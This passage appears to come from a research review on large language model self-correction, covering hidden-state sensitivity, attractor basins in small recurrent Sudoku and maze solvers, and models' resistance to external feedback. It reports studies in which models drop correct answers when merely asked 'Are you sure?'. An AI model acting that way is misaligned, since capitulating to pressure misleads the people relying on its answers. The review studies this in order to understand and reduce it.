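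Kelly considers the strongest test to be one for path dependence, where how the model reached a mode affects how hard it is to leave, even when the context is the same. But an unsteered transformer computes its hidden states from the text, so identical texts give identical states, and if the texts differ, that difference could explain the result.

Kelly proposes the coefficient but reports no measurements. Applying it to errors would require questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, equal pushes toward the right and wrong answers, and undisturbed continuations of both correct and incorrect runs.

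## Measurements inside the network

A return rate measures only where a disturbed run ends up. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also measure how far a disturbance moves the hidden state, even before the model writes anything. In principle, they could then test whether critique makes a model's state more stable without making its answers more accurate.

### Adding noise to the prompt

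The most direct test comes from Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, who gave short yes-or-no factual questions to three open-weight models. A model first converts each token of a prompt into a vector called an embedding. Okutomi added Gaussian noise to every entry of these vectors, meaning small random numbers from a normal distribution (here with standard deviation σ = 0.01). The sensitivity of the hidden state h at a given layer is then

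S = ‖h(noisy) − h(clean)‖ / ‖ε‖

where ε is the noise, the double bars denote a vector's length, and h is the state at the last token. Okutomi averaged S over 40 draws of noise per question. The measurement was then repeated with a self-critical prompt, which told the model to check for missing evidence or counterarguments before answering.

| Model | S at final layer, standard prompt | S at final layer, self-critical prompt | Change |
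|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.97 | 10.15 | −40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 15.12 | 9.42 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.51 | 4.13 | −8% |

Sensitivity also fell at the earlier layers that Okutomi measured. At first sight, this is what a deepening basin would look like from inside.

However, Okutomi took these measurements before the models had answered. The self-critical prompt asked the models to take care with a first answer, so the result shows how an instruction affects a model's state, not what happens when a model re-examines its own answer. S also measures only how far one disturbance moves the state in one pass through the network, not whether the state later returns to where it was.

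The larger problem is prompt length. The noise has one entry for each of D embedding dimensions at each of T tokens, so its typical size is

‖ε‖ ≈ σ√(TD)

A longer prompt therefore makes the denominator of S larger. The numerator covers only the last token and may not grow at the same rate. If it stayed constant, a self-critical prompt 2.8 times as long as the standard one would produce Llama's entire drop, compared with 2.6 times for DeepSeek and 1.2 times for Qwen. Since the questions are short, a sentence or two of extra instructions could plausibly double or triple the length, and Okutomi reports no control for prompt length.

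Prompt length may not be the full explanation, because similar wording should lengthen the prompt by a similar factor for every model, yet Qwen's sensitivity barely fell. Okutomi also replaced questions with rewordings that kept the meaning and measured how far the hidden state moved relative to its own size, a check that doesn't divide by the size of the noise. Under the self-critical prompt, the average shift fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 for DeepSeek and from 0.21 to 0.12 for Qwen.

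That makes a real effect more likely, but prompt length could still contribute. Adding instructions makes a larger share of the prompt identical in the original and reworded versions, so the final state should differ less. Testing a neutral instruction of the same length, such as a request for particular formatting, would show whether self-criticism itself matters.

### Are confident errors more fragile?

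Okutomi also compared 40 questions that a model had answered correctly and 40 that it had answered wrongly, all with at least 80% stated confidence. Hidden states moved about as much in both groups, whereas they should have moved more in the wrong group if confident errors came from fragile computation. Average sensitivity was 17.11 for the wrong group and 16.82 for the right group in Llama, 15.26 and 14.98 in DeepSeek, and 4.51 for both in Qwen.

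None of these differences was statistically significant, but that does not show that the groups are equal. In the longer paper, Okutomi therefore tested whether each model's whole confidence interval fell between −10% and +10%. The intervals for Llama and Qwen did, but DeepSeek's ran from −1.0% to +13.2%, so its result was inconclusive. Tests with different amounts of noise and with two smaller models also showed no consistent gap.

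The labels are the weak point of this comparison. The "confidently wrong" questions are those that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini got wrong, and Okutomi did not check which ones Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen got wrong. Suppose Llama is wrong on 60% of the questions labeled wrong and 30% of those labeled right. If its hidden state were 20% more sensitive when it was wrong, the two groups would differ by only about 6%, which is within Okutomi's margin.

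Okutomi measured sensitivity in the open-weight models and accuracy in GPT-4.1 mini, so the study didn't show any single model becoming more stable while staying wrong. The results fit the idea of a false fixed point and count somewhat against the view that confident errors are easy to dislodge, but they don't demonstrate that critique stabilises errors.

Low sensitivity has other possible explanations. Okutomi found that Qwen's internal activations are much larger than Llama's, so noise of a fixed size may have less effect once the network rescales them. The network may also compress related questions into a narrow region where it loses the distinction between true and false. The state could then move a normal distance, but not in a direction that changes the answer. Neither explanation requires an attractor, and Okutomi presents both as hypotheses.

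### Instability while the model is writing

Other measurements do link errors to instability. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, used only the probabilities that a model gives to its next token. Their signal at token t is

I(t) = D(t) + H(t)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and previous distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. H is entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Each transcript's score is the maximum value of I in that transcript.

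On 300 grade-school mathematics problems, a randomly chosen wrong transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen right one 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and settings, compared with 50% by chance. Longer transcripts have more opportunities for a spike, but when Chen and colleagues looked only at the first 50 tokens, the figure was still 61% for a Qwen model and 67% for a Llama model.

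This is compatible with Okutomi's result. With D alone, the Llama model's figure fell to 52%, so the signal depends heavily on entropy, which measures uncertainty. Okutomi compared only confident answers, which removes much of the variation that this signal detects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the signal misses errors that are "stable-but-wrong". On ReClor, a logical reasoning test where they say such errors dominate, higher instability tended to accompany right answers.

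The timing of the spike also mattered. In 100 transcripts from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter of the text and 14% when it peaked in the second half. Chen and colleagues call early instability corrective and late instability destructive. They argue that an early disruption leaves the model time to recover.

Only 14 of the 100 transcripts had a late peak, and two of those were right, so the true accuracy for that group could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 40%. More importantly, the labels depend on timing and the final answer. Nobody checked whether a transcript with an early peak contained an error that the model then fixed. The peak might mark a choice between two good ways to begin. The signal may help predict which answers will be wrong, but it doesn't identify corrections.

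### Fewer confident errors, mostly by abstaining

Okutomi's experiments on outputs used all 532 questions. A cautious prompt let GPT-4.1 mini decline to answer when a question was too vague, and the self-critical prompt added an explicit check. The table shows the results per 100 questions.

| | Must answer | Cautious | Self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 63.9 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| Wrong | 36.1 | 10.9 | 18.6 |
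| Declined | 0 | 57.3 | 42.9 |
| Wrong with high confidence | 21.1 | 2.8 | 6.4 |

Self-critique cut confident errors by more than two-thirds, but right answers fell by 25 and wrong ones by only about 18. Skipping the same share of questions at random would have left 36.5 right answers and 20.6 wrong ones, so the model was only slightly better than chance at choosing which to skip. Random skipping would also have cut confident errors to 12.0, which accounts for about three-fifths of the reduction. The rest could come from skipping riskier questions or from stating lower confidence.

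Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the penalty for declining to answer. Okutomi scored answers by squared error and gave abstentions a penalty of 0.25, the same as for a 50% guess. The self-critical prompt scored better than forced answers with that penalty, but worse when the penalty was 0.40.

A stricter version was closer to what most people mean by self-reflection. The model proposed an answer, criticised it, and listed any reasons not to commit to it. On 335 held-out questions, it committed to an answer half the time, and confident errors fell to 1.5%. But only 49.7% of its committed answers were right, compared with 63.3% when it was forced to answer the same questions. Raising the confidence threshold increased accuracy to 80%, but the model then answered only 13.4% of the questions. The critique made the model less willing to give confident answers, but there was little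 sign that it corrected them.

### Answers that waver between layers

A model that has to answer again and can't abstain often keeps changing its answer. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked several models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and then told them, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions. A model that picked yes or no at random each time would do that on at most 17% of them. GPT-3.5 was therefore alternating, much as the paraphrasing models did, and the prompt was pushing it away from whichever answer it had just given.

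Zhang and colleagues examined this process in three Llama models using a tuned lens, a tool that translates the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. They tracked which answer was ahead at each layer. In their examples, the correct answer's lead grew through the later layers on the first attempt but hovered around zero after the challenge. Across all the questions, the leading answer changed with an average frequency of 14.1% during self-correction, compared with 8.3% during the first answer.

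These changes happen between layers within a single pass, so they are not successive rounds of reconsideration. They may also be a symptom of uncertainty rather than a cause of failure, since when two options have nearly equal scores, small fluctuations will more often change which one scores higher.

"Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" had very similar effects inside Llama 3 8B. The average divergence between the scores they produced was 0.0186, compared with 0.1074 between "Are you sure?" and the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question implies to the model that its answer is wrong. That fits the FlipFlop results, but the two challenges also share the other features of a second turn, including the earlier answer in the context. A neutral request to repeat the answer might produce similar scores, so the comparison needs to include one.

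Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the input to see which most supported the final answer. The revision prompt was most often the strongest influence when a model abandoned a correct answer. When a model kept a correct answer, the strongest influence was usually the original question and never the model's own first answer.

One proposed mechanism for entrenchment is that a model's earlier text becomes evidence for its conclusion. In this experiment, that text was a single word with no supporting argument, so the mechanism had little chance to operate. The result does suggest that seeing its own answer isn't the main reason a model repeats it.

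Repeating the question after the challenge tests the claim that the revision prompt draws the model away from the question. The repetition reduced the share of right answers lost from 34.0% to 23.1% for GPT-3.5 and from 58.8% to 52.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhang and colleagues got a much larger effect by fine-tuning the models on four to ten examples of keeping a correct answer when challenged. The rates below are calculated from their published accuracies.

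| Model | Right answers changed, before → after training | Wrong answers changed, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% → 0% | 29% → 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% → 0% | 52% → 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% → 0% | 68% → 2% |

Before training, Llama changed right and wrong answers at almost the same rate when challenged. After training, it kept nearly all its answers, right or wrong. Its accuracy after the challenge rose from 49.2% to 70.3%, but that was only 0.7 points above its first attempt. This is better evidence than the noise measurements that a model can become stable without becoming better at correction, because the changes in stability and correction occurred in the same model. GPT-4o was the exception, as it stopped changing right answers but still corrected a quarter of its wrong ones.

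### Revision prompts as a push in one direction

Self-correction looks more successful when the prompt states what the revised text should be like. In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to make a text less toxic or an action more ethical. They averaged the hidden states over each response and subtracted the first response's average from the revised response's average. They compared this shift with a steering vector, the difference between average hidden states for non-toxic and toxic text.

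The shifts pointed partly along the steering vectors, even when the vectors came from an unrelated dataset. A prompt for more toxicity reversed the direction, and a prompt for more concise text produced a weaker match. But part of this agreement is almost automatic, because Lee and colleagues measured the shift on the text the model had written. Less toxic text should have the hidden states typical of such text, whatever led the model to write it.

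Their intervention is better evidence that the direction affects behaviour. They added the average shift to a model's activations without a revision prompt, and this reduced toxicity more than the prompt did in all six models. They reported the strongest effect from the many layers and strengths they tried but kept the prompt's wording fixed, so the comparison favours the intervention. The result still shows that moving the hidden state in this direction is enough to change the output.

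Such a prompt acts like the push h in the earlier worked example, and the instruction determines its direction. One instruction raised Qwen2.5 7B's average moral score from 0.87 to 0.99, and the opposite instruction lowered it from 0.88 to 0.09. When the models revised four times to reduce toxicity, 83% to 94% of the total reduction occurred in the first round.

*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that this kind of self-correction is superficial, because the instruction gives the model a way to produce moral output without making its hidden states more moral. That is in some tension with the shifts that Lee and colleagues found, but in both accounts the prompt supplies a direction, such as "be less toxic". A factual review prompt can't do this, because "be correct" doesn't specify whether the answer is yes or no.

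### Convergence across layers and across rounds

The concept-attractor account of Chytas and Singh makes the most literal use of attractors inside the network. They proposed that the layers act as an iterated function system, which would explain why prompts about the same subject end up close together at particular layers. An iterated function system is a finite set of contractions, maps that bring any two points closer together by at least some fixed factor. Repeatedly applying all the maps to any starting set leads to the same limiting set, called the attractor. If the system has only one contraction, the attractor is a single point.

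They measured the clustering by comparing distances between prompts before the first layer and at a later one. Different subjects clustered at different layers, such as 19 for programming languages and 18 for literature in Llama 3.1 8B. They usually estimated an attractor by averaging the hidden states of the prompts in a cluster. To connect the clusters with the theory, they fitted a map of the form

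φ(V) = M·V + t

for each concept, where V is a hidden state, M is a matrix and t is a vector. They chose M, t and the number of repetitions so that applying φ repeatedly to the initial states came as close as possible to the states at the cluster's layer.

This describes the clusters more than it tests the hypothesis. The fitting procedure required M to be a contraction, so it could not have detected any other behavior in the network. It also used only the start and end points, although the network applies different weights at each layer in between. A single contraction sends every starting point to the same place. The map fitted to questions about *The Lord of the Rings* would therefore send questions about Python there too, so it can't explain how the network separates the subjects.

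The state also does not stay where the cluster forms. The remaining layers process it further, and questions about Gandalf and Mount Doom get different answers. Paths that pass close together and then separate are not an attractor under this article's definitions.

Chytas and Singh changed behaviour by adding or subtracting their averages. For instance, subtracting the average state for toxic text lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7 in a Llama 2 model. But this is activation steering. Like the intervention by Lee and colleagues, it works if the direction is meaningful, whether or not the layers contract.

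Even a perfect demonstration of contraction across layers would be weak evidence about what happens over rounds of reflection. Each round starts again from the embeddings of a text, and only the text the model wrote carries over from the last round. Suppose the layers reduce the difference between two states to a hundredth of its original size, leaving them at 0.496 and 0.504. If the model writes "no" below 0.5 and "yes" above it, the next round begins with two quite different texts despite the contraction within each pass. A model can also repeat the same answer in every round even if small differences grow through its layers.

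Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, looked across rounds and found that repeated instructions improved a model's performance and reduced its uncertainty until performance settled. But a model can also become more certain of a wrong answer, and average performance doesn't show which questions improved. To link changes in hidden states to changes in answers, researchers could give a model several right and wrong drafts for the same question, let it revise each one repeatedly, and compare the hidden states at the same point in every round. If the hidden states from right and wrong drafts converged, the question would have a single attractor, and the final answers would show whether it was the right one. If they stayed apart, the outcome would depend on the first draft.

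## Small recurrent models whose basins can be mapped

Some networks much smaller than language models read a puzzle, update a fixed-size internal vector many times with the same rule, and then decode an answer from it. An experimenter can start that vector anywhere and track where it goes, so these networks have basins in the literal sense. Language models have no obvious fixed-size state that is updated this way.

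One update has the form

z(t+1) = F(z(t), x)

where x is the puzzle, z is the latent state (the hidden state that carries over between updates) and F is a network with the same weights every time. Most studies use Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard 9×9 puzzles, and Maze-Hard, which asks for the best path through a 30×30 maze. The networks typically have 5 to 27 million parameters and learn from about 1,000 puzzles. Because anyone can check a finished grid against the rules, researchers can test separately whether a state is stable and whether it is correct.

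### True and false fixed points in one puzzle

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network from 2025, applies its update up to 16 times and solves 55% of Sudoku-Extreme. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) decoded the model's answer after every update and plotted the path of its state along the two directions in which the state varied most. Averaged over many puzzles, the error fell smoothly. On a single puzzle, it usually dropped to a fairly low level and stayed there for many updates before falling suddenly to zero, if it reached zero at all.

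Ren and Liu sorted the runs into four classes by looking at the plots:

| Class | What the state does | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few updates | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers near a wrong state, then leaps to the solution | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates without settling | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles at a fixed point | Wrong |

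They then took one puzzle from the second class and started the state at many points across the plot. States that started closer to the solution reached it in one or two updates. Those that started closer to the wrong point went there and stayed for a long and variable time or for the whole run. A clear line separated the two regions, as in the earlier example with one right and one wrong answer.

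Ren and Liu call both points attractors, but a wrong state that a run eventually leaves isn't strictly an attractor. The update contains no randomness, so a state inside a basin can't leave it. The runs that escaped must have been passing slowly through a region with a weak pull. The runs that stayed may have been in a real basin, or 16 updates may have been too few for them to leave.

To find out what makes the wrong point attractive, Ren and Liu counted conflicts, which are surplus copies of a digit in a row, column or box. The wrong point lay in a shallow minimum of this count. Along the straight line from there to the solution, the count rose slightly and then fell to zero, so a process that accepted only immediate improvements would stop at the wrong point. They caution that it would be premature to say the network minimises conflicts.

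On very easy puzzles, the network had the opposite problem: its correct answers were not always stable. When Ren and Liu blanked out one row or one cell of a finished grid, the network held a stable answer only about 75% of the time. In other cases it found the solution and then changed it, or failed to fill in a single missing cell. It had trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved copies of the puzzles to the training data eliminated these failures.

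The other two remedies gave the network more attempts at each puzzle. One renamed the digits to create nine equivalent puzzles that are new to the network. The other ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. Both remedies chose the final answer by a vote among the answers from runs that the network had ended itself. The table gives accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme.

| Extra attempts | Original training | With partly solved puzzles added |
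|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

On Maze-Hard, the saved versions did most of the work, raising accuracy from 74.5% to 92.1%.

Each extra attempt starts again under different conditions rather than repairing a wrong state, and the vote works because right answers agree with each other more often than wrong ones. Ren and Liu conclude that the network is guessing more than reasoning. The sudden drops in error are weak evidence for this, since one correct deduction in a Sudoku can determine many other cells at once. The effect of renaming the digits is better evidence, because a solver that relied only on the rules would do equally well whatever the digits were called.

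### Delays near almost-correct answers

A run can also spend a long time near a wrong answer that isn't stable. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, mapped these delays in four architectures, each on a different task: Sudoku, mazes, an arithmetic game called Countdown, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For each puzzle, they chose two random directions u and v in the latent space and started the network at

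z(0) = z₀ + a·u + b·v

on a 200×200 grid of values of a and b. They coloured each of the 40,000 points by the number of updates before the decoded answer stopped changing.

Easy puzzles gave smooth maps. On hard ones, the regions of fast and slow convergence were so finely interwoven that a tiny change in the starting state could make convergence take much longer. Some of the patterns were fractals, with similar detail at every magnification, while others became simpler at finer scales.

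To measure this complexity, Lai and colleagues divided each map into boxes, calculated the entropy of the convergence times in each box, and averaged the results. This basin entropy rose strongly with the average number of updates a puzzle needed. Part of that relationship arises because a wider range of convergence times allows higher entropy. If every run in a box takes two or three updates, the entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, but with 20 possible times it can reach 3.0. Their test of how the boundaries change with magnification is better evidence of fractal structure.

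The delays arise near saddle points. A saddle point is a fixed point that attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others, like a mountain pass, where the ground rises along the ridge and falls along the road across it. A state that comes close to a saddle can take a long time to leave, and it stays forever only if its displacement along the repelling direction is exactly zero. If each update multiplies that displacement by 1.4, growing from 0.01 to 1 takes about 14 updates, and growing from 0.0001 to 1 takes about 27.

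Lai and colleagues decoded states near the saddles and found nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a few repeated digits and maze paths that ran into dead ends. Two runs that start from almost the same state can pass a saddle on opposite sides, move far apart and still reach the same solution. This is transient chaos, in which small differences grow rapidly for a while but the system eventually settles. The decoded answer changed most often on puzzles where neighbouring runs separated most.

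So the "trap" in the paper's title is a delay. Lai and colleagues left out any map in which fewer than 90% of the starting states reached the model's final answer. Their statistics therefore cover only puzzles on which nearly all runs end at the same answer, and can't be used to estimate how common stable wrong answers are.

Their training experiment does show one way stable wrong answers can disappear. They trained a small network to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, where every value is 0, 1 or 2, giving 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, most runs went smoothly to the nearest of many stable wrong answers. At about 150,000 training steps, those wrong answers lost their stability and became saddles, and runs began to reach the true solution, though they still slowed down in what had been the wrong basins. At least in this network, learning to correct errors meant making wrong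 answers unstable, which also made reasoning longer and less predictable.

### Telling a delay from a trap

More updates can help a model that is slow to reach the answer but not one that is trapped, so comparing short and long runs can distinguish the two. In *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) make this comparison for the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller relative of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. They allowed it up to 6,400 updates per puzzle and scored the longer runs in two ways. One gave credit if a correct grid appeared at any point, and the other counted only the grid selected by the model's own halting score.

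| Task | Standard run | Long run, correct at any point | Long run, model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 86.0% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Maze-Hard | 91.6% | 91.6% | 85.1% |
| Tapa (a shading puzzle) | 72.8% | 75.4% | 67.7% |

Most of the failed Sudoku runs just needed more updates. On Maze-Hard, thousands of extra updates solved no additional puzzles on average, so the remaining runs were either stuck at wrong answers or still moving without finding the right one. Longer runs also lowered the final Maze-Hard score, because they gave the model more wrong grids to choose from.

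When Shi and colleagues pushed failed Tiny Recursive Model states in random directions and let them continue, none recovered at any strength they tested. Disturbing the initial state worked better, but on a selected set of hard failures, the chance of recovery had already dropped sharply after two updates. The method in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* adds noise throughout several runs, so that some can escape bad basins, and keeps the run the model scores highest. In tests by Shi and colleagues, this raised accuracy from 86.0% to 98.3% on Sudoku-Extreme, but only from 91.6% to 91.8% on Maze-Hard.

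Changing the puzzle was more effective. Shi and colleagues chose a cell where the model's top two choices were close, filled in a value other than its current prediction, and started again. On one Sudoku puzzle, the original wrong state changed by only about 0.00002% per update, but with the guessed digit in place it changed by 22.5%, so it was no longer a resting point. The model then reached the solution. Computer-assisted proofs for 4×4 Sudoku networks confirmed that changing the input can make a wrong attractor merge with an unstable fixed point and vanish. The same thing happens in the earlier worked example when the push h exceeds 0.385.

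The full method searches over many such guesses and over equivalent versions of the puzzle. It solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme and 99.1% of Maze-Hard without an answer checker. The guesses come from the model's own predictions, so this is a case of improvement without external feedback. Recovery depended on whether the guess was right and replaced a digit the model had got wrong, so the method has to try many guesses.

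### Training correct answers to be attractors

If a network's success depends on its starting point, one solution is to train it to reach the same result from every start. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) called this property path independence in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. For example, the rule x′ = (x + 1)/2 is path independent because repeatedly applying it approaches 1 from any starting value, while x′ = x + 1 is path dependent because its result depends on the starting value and the number of steps.

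To measure path independence, the researchers ran a network on one problem, then ran it again on the same problem, starting from the final state it had reached on a different problem. The score is the cosine similarity between the two results, where 1 means they point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, a network that scored 1.00 solved every maze, and one that scored 0.32 averaged 87% accuracy. When the researchers searched for the most harmful starting states, the first network still solved every maze, while the second network's accuracy fell to 0%.

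The link between path independence and accuracy appears to be causal. Training from random starting states or with varying numbers of updates raised both on a task about running totals of binary digits, while penalizing path independence lowered both. But a network that always reached the same wrong answer would also be perfectly path independent, so Anil and colleagues limit their hypothesis to networks that already fit their training data.

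In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) applied the idea to Sudoku and mazes by training with random starting states and a little noise at every update. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 82.2% on a set of mazes with unique solutions, but only from 84.8% to 86.4% on Sudoku-Extreme. Running the model for longer on each Sudoku, from 128 different starts, raised Sudoku accuracy to 99.8%.

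To choose among the 128 runs, they took the one whose state was changing least. Before the special training, this method could do worse than a majority vote, because the network also settled on wrong answers. Afterwards it did as well or better, but stability indicated correctness only on tasks where training had linked the two. When Shi and colleagues trained the same design on Tapa, it solved 17.4% of the puzzles without a checker, far fewer than the ordinary Tiny Recursive Model.

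*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) shows most directly how feeding a model its own answer can stabilise an error. A flow model turns random noise into a solution in small steps, here predicting the entire Sudoku grid at each step. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues also gave the network its previous prediction to revise. With the usual training method, this raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 13.1% to 32.6%. But as the rounds continued, the network became more confident in wrong answers, with successive predictions growing more alike while their error against the true solution increased.

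Helbling and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. During training, the "previous prediction" came from a single pass over a mixture of noise and the correct solution, so it was often a good guide. In use, it came from many rounds of the network's own output, including confident mistakes. Their remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, runs the network on its own output during training and uses the result as the previous prediction, while keeping the correct solution as the target. This teaches the network to correct the kinds of mistakes it makes in use.

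Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose to 99.2%. Under the usual training, convergence (a small change between rounds) did not predict whether an answer was right (an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing), but under Fixed-Point Forcing it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (1.00). Fixed-Point Forcing came as a second stage of 100,000 training steps, so longer training may explain part of the gain in accuracy. It is less likely to explain the rise in AUROC.

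*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) trains Attractor Models, whose output is a fixed point, meaning a state that the update leaves almost unchanged. A numerical solver finds this state, and training adjusts the network so that the state gives the right answer. Because the training calculation uses the final state instead of tracing back through every update, memory use stays constant however many updates the solver needs. With 27 million parameters, the model solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of Maze-Hard. With 7 million, it solved only 54.3% and 46.7%, compared with 74.7% and 85.3% for a Tiny Recursive Model of the same size.

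A model that solves for a fixed point can still reach the wrong one. In the retest by Shi and colleagues, Attractor Models produced a correct path for 80.7% of the Maze-Hard puzzles but selected a correct one for only 53.6%. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) describes a design that has a fixed point whatever the network's weights, and reports that the model still settles on a stable but wrong grid for a few Sudoku puzzles.

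Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also built language models of 140 to 770 million parameters in which one network proposes the next token's representation and a second refines it. After training, the first proposal was already so close to the fixed point that one round of refinement gave the best results, and skipping refinement made them only slightly worse. Kang and colleagues found something similar in reasoning transcripts, where training on reflection mostly improved the first answer.

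### What carries over to models that reflect in text

Looped language models are an intermediate case because they repeat a block of layers several times before producing each token. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the states of one such model, Huginn, approach fixed points, while those of another, Ouro, do not. The difference comes from training. When a model that had always trained with five loops, using gradients from all of them, ran for 64 loops, its perplexity rose by over 25%, meaning it predicted text less well. Using gradients from only the last two loops limited the increase to 2%. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that these loops often settle into a cycle in which each layer returns to its own fixed state on every pass.

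These fixed points arise within the computation of a single token, whereas a model that reflects in text works from a growing transcript. A small recurrent network's basins are the same at its hundredth update as at its first, so a wrong basin doesn't get deeper the longer the state stays there. Small networks can therefore show how a state gets trapped in a wrong basin, but not how accumulating text makes an error harder to correct.

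They also receive the puzzle again at every update. In a small language model, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad found that 12.4% of tokens converged when the refining network saw the first proposal only at the start, compared with 99.7% when it saw the proposal every time. A language model usually keeps the question in its context, but a growing amount of other text competes with it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that repeating the question after a challenge helped models keep correct answers.

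Sampling noise makes a language model less likely to become permanently trapped than the deterministic Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but random variation may not be enough in practice. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that randomly switching to a second language model helped a system escape attractors on mathematics problems, while rephrasing the problem or raising the temperature did not give the same improvement. Renaming the digits worked for the Sudoku network because it processed the renamed puzzle as a new one. A language model trained on many phrasings of similar problems may respond to a rephrased question much as it did to the original.

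Training is probably the largest difference. The small networks practise on puzzles with checkable solutions, and most are trained toward the correct answer at many points in a run. Reinforcement learning for language models often rewards only the final answer, which does not specifically train a model to make that answer stable under further revision. Kang and colleagues trained models on transcripts containing corrected mistakes and saw no improvement in error correction. Fixed-Point Forcing suggests this was because the mistakes came from other models. A closer test would be to collect a language model's own confident errors, place them in its context, and train it to produce the right answer.

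## Experiments on getting a model out of a wrong answer

Researchers have tried four main ways of getting a language model out of a wrong answer: giving it external feedback, starting again from scratch, training it to correct itself, and placing it inside a program that controls each revision. In the earlier worked example, information pushes the state towards the correct answer, randomness gives it a new starting point, and a new update rule reshapes the basins.

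| Way out | New information about the answer | Added randomness | Changed update rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| External feedback | Yes | No | No |
| Fresh start | No | Yes | No |
| Training | Only during training | No | Yes |
| Structured loop | No | Yes, if it draws extra samples | Yes, through prompts and stopping rules |

### Feedback that models fail to use

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested external feedback under nearly ideal conditions in *Feedback Friction*. A solver model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini is given the correct answer, along with a full solution where one exists, and explains the mistake without revealing the answer. A filter masks the final answer if the explanation includes it. The solver then tries again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in its context.

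The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. Across nine tasks, they typically improved quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below their target accuracy, the score they would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best solvers finished 15–25% below target on AIME 2024 and 3–8% below on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions.

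Because the loop stops at the first right answer, accuracy would have approached 100% if the recovery rate had stayed constant. The plateau means that recovery had nearly stopped on the remaining questions, either because the errors became entrenched as the history grew or because those questions were the hardest from the start. Presenting the remaining wrong answers in a new conversation, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish between these explanations.

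The best evidence that models get stuck comes from runs in which the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. On a four-option question, a solver that never repeated a rejected option would find the right one by its fourth attempt, but after ten attempts Maverick had solved only about 86% of GPQA. On the rest, it almost certainly kept choosing options already marked wrong, and Jiang and colleagues saw solvers return to the same one or two choices. Tao and colleagues' test gave a single right-or-wrong signal, so it could not distinguish repeating a rejected option from switching to another wrong one.

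To find out why errors persisted under the detailed feedback, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed 63–65% of the failures on MMLU Pro to resistance, meaning that Claude did not follow clear and accurate feedback. The share was about 72% on trivia questions, 86–100% on GPQA and 100% on AIME. Most of the other failures involved poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the labels they checked.

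Some of these percentages rest on very few questions. The figure for Claude with extended thinking on GPQA, 85.7%, is six out of seven. "Resistance" also covers cases where a model tries to follow the feedback but lacks the skill or knowledge to do so. In one of the paper's examples, Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, and the feedback suggests that another cereal came first but doesn't name it. Scout repeats "wheat", which is a defensible answer, and the feedback gives it little reason to prefer any particular alternative.

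Two remedies helped only partly. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made answers more varied but barely more accurate. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the solver had already tried worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target. If this method fails for ten rounds on a four-option question, the samples must have kept missing the correct option.

The researchers also looked for causes, but found no link between resistance and the model's confidence, the popularity of the people and things in the question, or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so getting stuck seems to depend on the model as well as the question.

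Feedback still helps on average. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved the problem in 89% of naturalistic cases with feedback and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. But the judge also saw the feedback, so the comparison favours responses written to satisfy it.

### Program tests and proof checkers

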